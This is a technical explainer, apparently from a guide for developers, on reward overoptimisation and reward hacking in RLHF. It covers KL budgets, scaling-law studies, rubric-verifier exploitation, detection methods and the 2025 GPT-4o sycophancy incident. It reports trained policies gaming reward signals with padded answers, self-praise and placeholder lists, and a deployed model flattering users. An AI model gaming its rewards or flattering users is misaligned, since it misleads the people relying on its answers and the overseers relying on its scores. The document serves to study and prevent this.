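A trial that is too short can favour an evaluator that improves the model quickly at first but makes it worse later. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at around step 130 of 460, and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. A trial that stopped at step 100 would have missed both declines. Before committing to an evaluator, the developer should continue the most promising run well beyond the trial and have people judge its outputs again.

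## Setting how hard to optimise against the signal

Training a policy for too long against even a well-chosen evaluator can make it worse. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in RLHF runs where the reward keeps climbing while scores on separate tests peak and then decline. Researchers call this overoptimisation. To avoid it, developers often set a KL budget, a limit in nats on how far training may move the policy.

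### Why quality rises and then falls

Early in training, the policy's answers resemble those the evaluator learned from, so higher-scoring answers are usually better. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation then leads the policy to produce less familiar answers, whose scores can depend mostly on superficial features that used to accompany quality.

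Random errors do not explain the decline. Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then 1 point better on average, and one that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better. Half of the apparent improvement is error, but average quality still rises with the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula and concludes that a decline must have some other cause, most likely a change in how scores relate to quality.

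Suppose raters compared answers of up to 300 words, and the longer ones were better because they covered more. A reward model trained on these comparisons may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. If a policy's answers then grow from 100 to 300 words, they improve, but if they grow to 900 words, they get worse while their score keeps rising.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall affordably by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the reference evaluator in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against each small reward model, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the reference evaluator.

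Two simple curves fitted the results. With d = √KL, they are

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The gain is the rise in the reference evaluator's average score, in standard deviations. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in the training objective. Roughly, α reflects how much the reward model helps at first, and β reflects how quickly its guidance gets worse.

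If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve gives these gains:

| KL (nats) | d | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 3.13 | 1.77 | 1.14 |
| 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 12.5 | 3.54 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at 1.25 when KL is 6.25 and disappears by a KL of 25. Stopping at half the best KL loses 9% of the peak gain, while continuing to twice the best KL loses 17%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early rather than late.

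For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n, provided the evaluator gives no ties:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

A policy that gave only answers from the top 1/n of the evaluator's ranking would have a divergence of log n. Best-of-n sometimes selects a lower-ranked answer because none of its n samples is in the top 1/n, so its divergence is almost 1 nat smaller. For n = 16, it is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

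In the example above, best-of-16 gains 0.99, or 79% of the peak. Reaching the peak would take about 1,400 samples per prompt, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion, so few developers would sample enough answers to do harm. With a worse reward model, such as one with a β of 0.5, the gain would peak at about six samples and disappear at about 150.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then tested it with up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and its predictions held.

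Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Best-of-n only chooses among the starting policy's answers, while each step of reinforcement learning further changes the policy. Some of those changes increase KL without affecting the reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a KL of 7.4 and falls to zero at about 55. A developer therefore can't apply a KL budget from best-of-n to PPO. In a forum discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, one of the researchers wrote that they had used KL mostly because earlier work did.

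Larger reward models had a lower β, so policies could gain more from them before quality declined. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at nearly the same KL for both.

Collecting new labels during training should delay the decline. If the developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. At the peak of the reinforcement learning example, two rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to 2.30. This assumes each new reward model is as reliable around its own starting policy as the first was around the original. Gao and colleagues did not test this assumption.

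*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length changed the results at a given KL but did not prevent the decline in answer quality and may have made it worse, so excess length was probably not the only cause. GPT-4 judged the answers in place of people.

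Using a model as the reference could make the safe range look wider than it is. Gao and colleagues built their small reward models and their reference evaluator on the same GPT-3 family, so the two may share errors. If both overrate a confident tone, the reference score can keep rising after people would have noticed a decline. The reference evaluator also labelled pairs without the inconsistency of human raters. Its mistakes counted as correct, so the experiment could not measure the labelling gap.

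### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. More labels do not raise it if K is smaller, and a larger KL budget does not raise it if log M is smaller.

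Their proof uses a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution and the starting policy picks answers without regard to quality. Raising the average of a normal distribution by g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2 nats. Limiting the divergence to K nats therefore limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, which is 2 when K is 2 and 4 when K is 8.

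The limit from the data arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of N normal draws is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, which grows very slowly with N. The average is about 3.9 standard deviations for 10,000 draws and 4.9 for a million.

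Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, so 5,000 comparisons are enough to rank 100 answers. The policy then picks the best relevant answer, or the best of a random subset if the KL budget is too small. When M is large, the logarithm of √(2M) is about half the logarithm of 2M, so the achievable gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. Noisy labels don't change the form of the result, because the policy can rank answers by how many of their comparisons they win.

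To test the formula, the team used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the reference evaluator. It labelled 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts that people had submitted to Chatbot Arena. The team trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each reward model then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the team recorded the highest gain that the reference evaluator gave for any n.

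For the smallest reward models, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, and one based on log M did practically as well, at 99.0%. A curve based on √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. For the two larger sizes, √log M fitted clearly better than log M when the labels had no noise. The results were similar when the team reweighted the answers to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

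These results support the formula more than they support its explanation. The answers to the new prompts did not appear in the training comparisons, so the reward models had to generalise to unfamiliar text. The proof represents this ability with a single number, p, the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In practice, p is hard to measure. The team also used no human labels, trained no policies, and found the best n using the reference evaluator, which a developer with only the reward model would not have.

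### What this means for buying labels

If K is not the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million multiplies the gain by

√(log 1,000,000 / log 10,000) = √1.5 ≈ 1.22

A hundred times as many comparisons therefore raise the gain by only about 22%. The cost rises from $5,000 to $500,000 at the 50 cents per human label that the Skywork team assumed. The first tenfold increase raises the gain by 12% for $45,000, and the second raises it by a further 10% for $450,000.

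These percentages are rough, and a million comparisons is more than three times the largest number Aouad and colleagues tested. If the gain grew with log M instead of its square root, it would rise by 50%. The simplified formula also leaves out p and the constant the team added to each fitted curve, and either could change the percentage. But all these versions imply that each additional label is worth much less than the one before.

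After the first tens of thousands of comparisons, a developer may gain more by improving label quality than by collecting more labels. The formula measures gain by the standards of whoever supplies the labels, so more comparisons from the same raters do not narrow the labelling gap.

The choice of prompts probably matters too. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts, so collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. All the compared answers came from the starting policy, so the experiments did not measure the value of labelling new answers as the policy changes.

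The model also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A hundred times as many comparisons would justify about 4.6 more nats, whatever the value of p. However, the total budget depends on p, so a developer can't use the formula to decide where to set it.

### Predicting the gain from human ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, describe a method called PACE, which uses people's ratings to predict how much a small amount of optimisation will help. The developer collects a few hundred outputs, has at least two people rate each one, and scores the same outputs with the evaluator. The predicted rise in the average human rating is

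gain ≈ A√K + BK

where K is the KL divergence, which Choi and colleagues write as d. This is the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, but the developer can calculate A and B before optimising anything.

A measures how strongly human ratings rise with the evaluator's score. B is a correction for the curve's shape, and when A is positive, a negative B means that the gain starts to level off. To calculate them, standardise the evaluator's scores so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the standardised score z, and let j be an output's human rating minus the average rating. Then

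A = √2 × average of jz

B = average of jz² − ⅔ × (average of jz) × (average of z³)

The last term allows for lopsided scores and is zero when they are symmetrical.

Suppose an evaluator gives a third of the outputs a low score, a third a middle score and a third a high score, and the three scores are equally spaced. People rate the three groups 2, 3.5 and 4 out of 5 on average.

| Evaluator's score | z | Human rating | j | jz | jz² |
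|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −1.22 | 2.0 | −1.17 | 1.43 | −1.75 |
| Middle | 0 | 3.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 1.22 | 4.0 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| Average | 0 | 3.17 | 0 | 0.82 | −0.17 |

A is then √2 × 0.82, or about 1.15, and B is −0.17. For a KL of 0.10, the predicted gain is 1.15 × 0.316 − 0.17 × 0.10, or about 0.35 points.

Checking the example shows that the formula is accurate at low KL but becomes unreliable as KL grows. PACE models optimisation as a shift in weight towards high-scoring outputs, in the same way as the ideal policy under a KL penalty. At a KL of 0.10, the high group makes up 53% of the outputs, the middle group 30% and the low group 17%. The average rating is then 3.51, a gain of 0.34, which is very close to the prediction. If the policy gave only outputs from the high group, KL would be 1.10 and the true gain 0.83, but the formula would predict 1.03.

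Choi and colleagues tested PACE on existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They calculated A and B from 30% of the outputs and predicted the gain on the other 70%, repeating this with 50 random splits. In most tests, one human rater served as the evaluator and the other raters' average was the target. The table shows the results at a KL of 0.10, in each collection's rating units.

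| Outputs | Evaluator | Actual gain | Average error using A and B | Average error using A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | One human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Translations | One human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories | One human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Summaries | GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

PACE's main advantage over the work on scaling laws is that it uses real human ratings. Its prediction errors were small compared with the gains, although in the GPT-4o test the error was 17% of the gain. The ratings may matter more than the formula, because the predictions were about as accurate when the researchers calculated the curve directly from the rated outputs and applied it to the other outputs.

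However, these tests reweighted existing outputs and didn't train a policy to write new ones, so they couldn't show what happens when training leads to outputs unlike any that people have rated. The researchers also limited their main predictions to a KL of 0.10, which is below even the 0.19 of best-of-2.

One further test used DPO to train a small policy, with a second reward model in place of human evaluators. The actual gain was 0.021, about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same KL. PACE's average error was 0.017, compared with 0.021 for predicting no gain. PACE therefore has little proven value for predicting the results of training.

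It can still be a cheap check before training. Rating each of 300 outputs twice, at five minutes per rating, would cost about $5,550 at Mercor's average rate. If A is close to zero or negative, even slight optimisation against the evaluator is unlikely to help, and the developer can look for a better evaluator.

### Choosing a KL budget

None of these formulas gives a KL budget in advance, so the developer must find one by having people judge outputs at several levels of optimisation.

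A developer can start with best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. The developer samples 64 answers to each of a few hundred prompts and finds the answer the evaluator scores highest among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. These correspond to KL divergences of 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 nats. People then compare each top-scoring answer with a randomly chosen one, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the best of 64 less often than the best of 16, the evaluator is already misleading at that level of optimisation.

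The KL at which this happens does not apply to reinforcement learning, but the reward model's score may be a rough guide. Gao and colleagues found that the relation between the reward model's score and the reference evaluator's was fairly similar for both methods. A developer could note the score at which people stopped seeing improvement and examine the policy closely when reinforcement learning reaches that score.

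During training, people can compare saved versions of the policy with the starting one as they would in a trial run, but at increasing KL divergence. They don't need to find the exact peak in quality, because versions near it are almost equally good. If two versions seem equally good, the one with the lower KL is safer.

A developer who uses a KL penalty still needs these checks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty made the policy level off sooner, but quality at a given KL was no better than without a penalty, so the effect was much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The same penalty coefficient can also lead to different KL distances with different reward models, so the developer should measure the KL that the policy has reached.

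A KL budget also limits only the average change across prompts, so a model can change a lot on a few prompts while the average stays small. In the earlier example, switching from mostly cautious to mostly confident health answers produced a KL divergence of about 1.76 nats. If health questions make up 1% of prompts, that switch raises the average by less than 0.02 nats. A budget of several nats would not prevent it, and people judging a random sample of 400 outputs would see only about four health answers.

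## Detecting and correcting reward hacking during training

A KL budget limits how far a policy moves, but it doesn't show what the policy learns. To find that out, a developer has to compare the evaluator's verdicts on the policy's current outputs with more reliable ones, repeatedly during training. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for rubric rewards and also separated the verifier's errors from omissions in the rubric, which need different remedies.

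### Training with one verifier and checking with three

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in four runs, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini scored responses against the rubrics in one run, and GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate and more expensive model, did so in the other.

Three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but had no influence on training. They graded the same answers against the same rubrics as in training, and the same formula turned their grades into a reference reward. Any difference between the training reward and the reference reward therefore comes from the grading.

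Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts. The team picked out the criteria that the training verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference models reject / weight of all new credits

If the new credits have a total weight of 40 and the reference models unanimously reject credits weighing 26, the rate is 65%. Counting only new credits excludes what the policy could already do.

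| Verifier used in training | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Using a more capable policy therefore did not protect against a weak verifier.

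The rate is a share, so it also rises when real improvements become scarce, even if wrong credits become no more common. The reference reward is clearer evidence of harm. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's own reward kept rising.

To check the reference models, the team compared them with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks per subject. On a 100-point accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally, the reference models scored 79 to 81. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the reference models did, some of the credits that counted against it may have been deserved. Some exploitation may also be missed, because a wrong credit doesn't count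 as exploitation if GPT-5.4 also accepts it, and GPT-5.4 and both training verifiers come from OpenAI and may share mistakes.

HealthBench served as a separate test, using physicians' rubrics that the policy had not trained on and GPT-4.1 as the grader. The original model scored 21.4%. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the policy reached 29.3% at step 200 but fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and still scored 31.6% at step 450. The team trained only once with each verifier, so the exact steps could differ in a repeat run.

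### How verifiers give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described why the verifier had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The table illustrates each group with the question about chest pain.

| Error | Share of wrong credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for emergency symptoms and what to do about them, but the answer only lists the symptoms |
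| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a statement that a heart problem is possible, but the answer only suggests seeing a doctor |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a warning about pain that spreads to the arm, but the answer mentions arm pain after exercise |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The marking instructions already required both verifiers to refuse credit unless an answer met every part of a criterion, so repeating the instruction is unlikely to help. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might help, but the team didn't test this.

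An overgenerous verifier is especially easy to exploit, because the policy needs to find only one kind of bad answer that earns credit. In answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria, and wrongly denied it on 7% and 4%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests generous verifiers on tasks for which a program can give the exact verdict. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained against deliberately weakened verifiers while the exact verifier scored every output. Training with one overgenerous verifier gave a lower true reward than training with the exact verifier in every repetition, though the difference was not always statistically significant. A second overgenerous verifier, built differently, reduced the true reward more.

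### When the rubric leaves something out

A more accurate verifier can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention, so the model trained in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, described earlier, could score well on the rubric and still lose to the original model on overall quality. The reference models' ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
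|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy had learned to include more in its answers, and their average length grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. It met 42.5% of the criteria about what an answer should contain, by weight, up from 27.6%, and the figure for safety disclaimers rose from 26% to 60%. The figure for criteria about what to avoid fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The longer answers contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims overall. When the team compared successive answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the content criteria had more false claims, but false claims were not a larger share of all their claims.

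However, the judges without a rubric had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers, and no physicians compared the two models.

A developer can tell whether the verifier or the rubric is at fault by collecting answers that scored well but that people dislike, then asking people to grade them with the same rubric. If the graders withhold credit that the verifier gave, the verifier is at fault, and a better verifier or clearer criteria should help. If they agree with every mark, the rubric is missing something. For example, a reply that recommends an overdose of aspirin can meet every criterion if none of them covers dosage, and the remedy is to add one that does.

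The problems can also occur together. A stronger verifier reduced the damage but did not remove it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 2.3 points with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by about 1 point with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points. To address the remaining damage, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest weighting the kinds of criteria differently, adding specific faults to the rubric or updating it during training, but they tested none of these. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric before training, which also targets omissions. A developer can combine this with changes to the training itself.

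### Warning signs during training

Reward hacking can't be detected from the training reward alone. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training reward peaked at or very near the end. The most useful sign of hacking is a training reward that keeps rising while an independent evaluator's score stalls or falls.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked this in similar runs in *Rubric Dropout*. GPT-4o-mini graded an 8-billion-parameter policy against rubrics during training. Every 20 steps, both it and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to prompts from a different source than the training prompts. On a difficult part of HealthBench, the policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% at step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the score from Claude fell 22 points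 from its peak.

If Claude were only stricter than GPT-4o-mini by a constant amount, its scores would be lower throughout training, but they wouldn't fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose. Claude's errors might still change as the policy's style changes, so the researchers also examined individual criteria and answers. They found that GPT-4o-mini was almost always too generous, and that answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

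Claude costs about 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini, which makes it too expensive for grading every training answer but not for regular checks. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the policy wrote about 53,000 answers every 25 steps. Having three reference models each grade 300 answers takes 900 gradings. Even if each of these cost 20 times as much as a training grade, running the check every 25 steps would add only about a third to the cost of grading.

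Answer length is easy to measure, but a sharp rise is only a reason to read the answers, not proof of hacking. In medicine, answers became 4.1 times as long with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. They also became 2.8 times as long with GPT-OSS-120B, although the policy trained with it improved on HealthBench for most of the run. Falling variety is another reason to read the answers. Late in Yang and colleagues' science run, the policy's word choices had become more predictable, and every answer reached the length limit.

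Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no second evaluator, the self-internalisation gap. The policy writes ten answers to each test prompt while it can see the rubric. The developer then calculates how likely the same policy would be to write those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average of (log probability per token without the rubric − log probability per token with it)

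If a token has a probability of 40% without the rubric and 50% with it, the difference in log-probability is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. A difference near zero means the policy already writes the kind of answer it would write if it could see the rubric. Answers written with the rubric visible make a good target, because the untrained medical model earned a reference reward of 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice what any trained policy reached without it.

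Across the four runs, the gap correlated with the reference reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, choosing the checkpoint by this measure lost at most 0.13 points of reference reward on a 100-point scale at all three policy sizes, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing by the training reward.

The measure can't detect what the rubric omits, because it tracks only how well the policy has learned the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving to the end, so a developer relying on it would have continued training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers to the policy's.

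### Reproducing reward hacking with a known bias

In an ordinary run, nobody knows when hacking began or which bias caused it, so there is no answer key for testing a warning system. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created one by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

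The bonus is 1 if an answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following prompts and on HealthBench prompts, using one bonus at a time. They defined the start of hacking as the point when the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

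Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It generally started earlier when good answers in the first 60 steps were as likely as poor ones to have the exploited feature. The blessing phrases and particular words fitted this pattern. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the policy took 460 steps or more to exploit it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because rewarding good answers also reinforces any other features they have.

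Once hacking had started, it usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps, so checking a policy every few hundred steps could miss most of the change. The exception was the run with the format bonus. The model could produce that format only 66% of the time even when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

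The harm appeared on only some tests. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, a policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1. But on ArenaHard, some of the hacked policies scored as well as the policies trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model grading that test also favoured the features that the bonuses rewarded.

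They then built an agent, a language model that can run searches and calculations over several steps, to find hacking in training logs. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the policy was exploiting, counted how often that feature appeared, and narrowed down when the increase began. The best version's estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six cases completely.

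The comparison covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A single planted feature is also easier to recognise than several real biases that develop together. Still, the result suggests that developers should compare answers from different stages of training, because a phrase that looks harmless in one answer becomes suspicious when it appears in nearly all of them.

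### Dropping criteria and stopping early

Yang and colleagues found that changing which criteria count towards the reward makes a rubric harder to exploit. Their method, Rubric Dropout, randomly leaves out some of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, when calculating a reward. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The verifier still marks the full rubric, so the method requires no extra marking.

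Suppose two answers in a group each beat the group's average by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. Training therefore gets a steadier signal for answers that are better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

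The table shows Claude's scores for the policy with 8 billion parameters. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score (%) | Medicine, late score (%) | Science, best score (%) | Science, late score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. It barely changed the best score in medicine and raised it by about two points in science. The benefit was less consistent for smaller policies, and dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Each setting had one run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

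The 600 steps covered the training prompts only about 1.3 times, so most prompts never came up again with different criteria. The early benefit probably came from general criteria that recur across prompts, such as good organisation. A policy can meet these by opening every reply with the same bulleted summary, but dropout makes this less reliable.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which gave better scores late in training for both subjects and every policy size. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differed most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it strengthened the criteria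 that the policy was learning to exploit.

Stopping early was more effective than dropout in these runs. Without dropout, the science policy scored 67.5% at its best checkpoint, about ten points above the late-training average with half the criteria dropped. But stopping at the right time requires an independent evaluator and saved checkpoints. Dropout is most useful as a margin of safety when those evaluations are infrequent or unreliable. It can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric, and neither can stopping when the reference reward peaks if that reward uses the same rubric. To catch what the rubric misses, the developer needs people or judges who compare whole answers without it.

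### Combining several evaluators

Another remedy is to train against an ensemble of several evaluators, so that the policy gains less from exploiting the errors of any one of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this at Google with reward models for summaries and chatbot answers. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data. They started from five separately pretrained models and fine-tuned each one five times, varying only the random choices made during fine-tuning.

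All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but their scores differed on the outputs that optimisation favoured. Given the same 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs scored different answers highest more than half the time. Their disagreement grew as a policy trained against one of them.

Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models by taking their average, their median, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four models score an off-topic answer −1 and the fifth scores it 3. The average is −0.2 and the median is −1, so the policy gains little from the fifth model's mistake. Because reward models' scores have no fixed zero point, the researchers also added a term to the training loss that keeps each pair's scores centred near zero.

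Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also proves mathematically that combining rewards can reduce hacking. But no way of combining scores corrects an error that every member makes. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, summaries became too short when models were rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when they were rewarded for general quality, and chatbot answers started following stock formats. The reward models had all learned from the same human comparisons, so they shared any misleading patterns in them.

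The same limit probably applies to rubric verifiers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, though not necessarily on the same answers. A developer should measure how often evaluators make mistakes on the same answers before paying to use several.

### Retraining the evaluator on fresh labels

Repeating the RLHF cycle with fresh labels trains the evaluator on the policy's current outputs, which adding more evaluators does not do. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this cycle four times with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model judged answers to 1,000 prompts in place of human labellers.

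The reward models became more reliable from round to round, and overoptimisation shrank. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Old comparisons presumably help the reward model detect faults that the policy no longer shows but could return to.

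The researchers also compared starting points for each round of training. Restarting from the original model was reliable but lost the progress made in earlier rounds. Continuing from the latest policy kept that progress, but it often kept unwanted behavior too, which later training could not always remove. A developer who finds serious hacking may therefore do better to return to an earlier version than to keep training the current one with a corrected reward.

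At Mercor's average rate, 1,000 fresh comparisons of five minutes each would cost about $9,250 per round. The cost for a real model could be much higher, since these results come from very small models and a perfectly consistent simulated labeller. Fresh labels also correct only the problems that labellers notice. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that an evaluator and a policy that keep adapting to each other can end up with the same blind spots. If the labellers like flattery, each new round of labels will reward it.

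### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were talking to. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

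Changing the weights of two reward signals can change which answer gets the higher total reward, even if each signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a balanced answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the balanced answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights or say how much each change contributed.

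The automated tests before release looked good, and so did a trial of the new model with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The company released the model because of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' unease.

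By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

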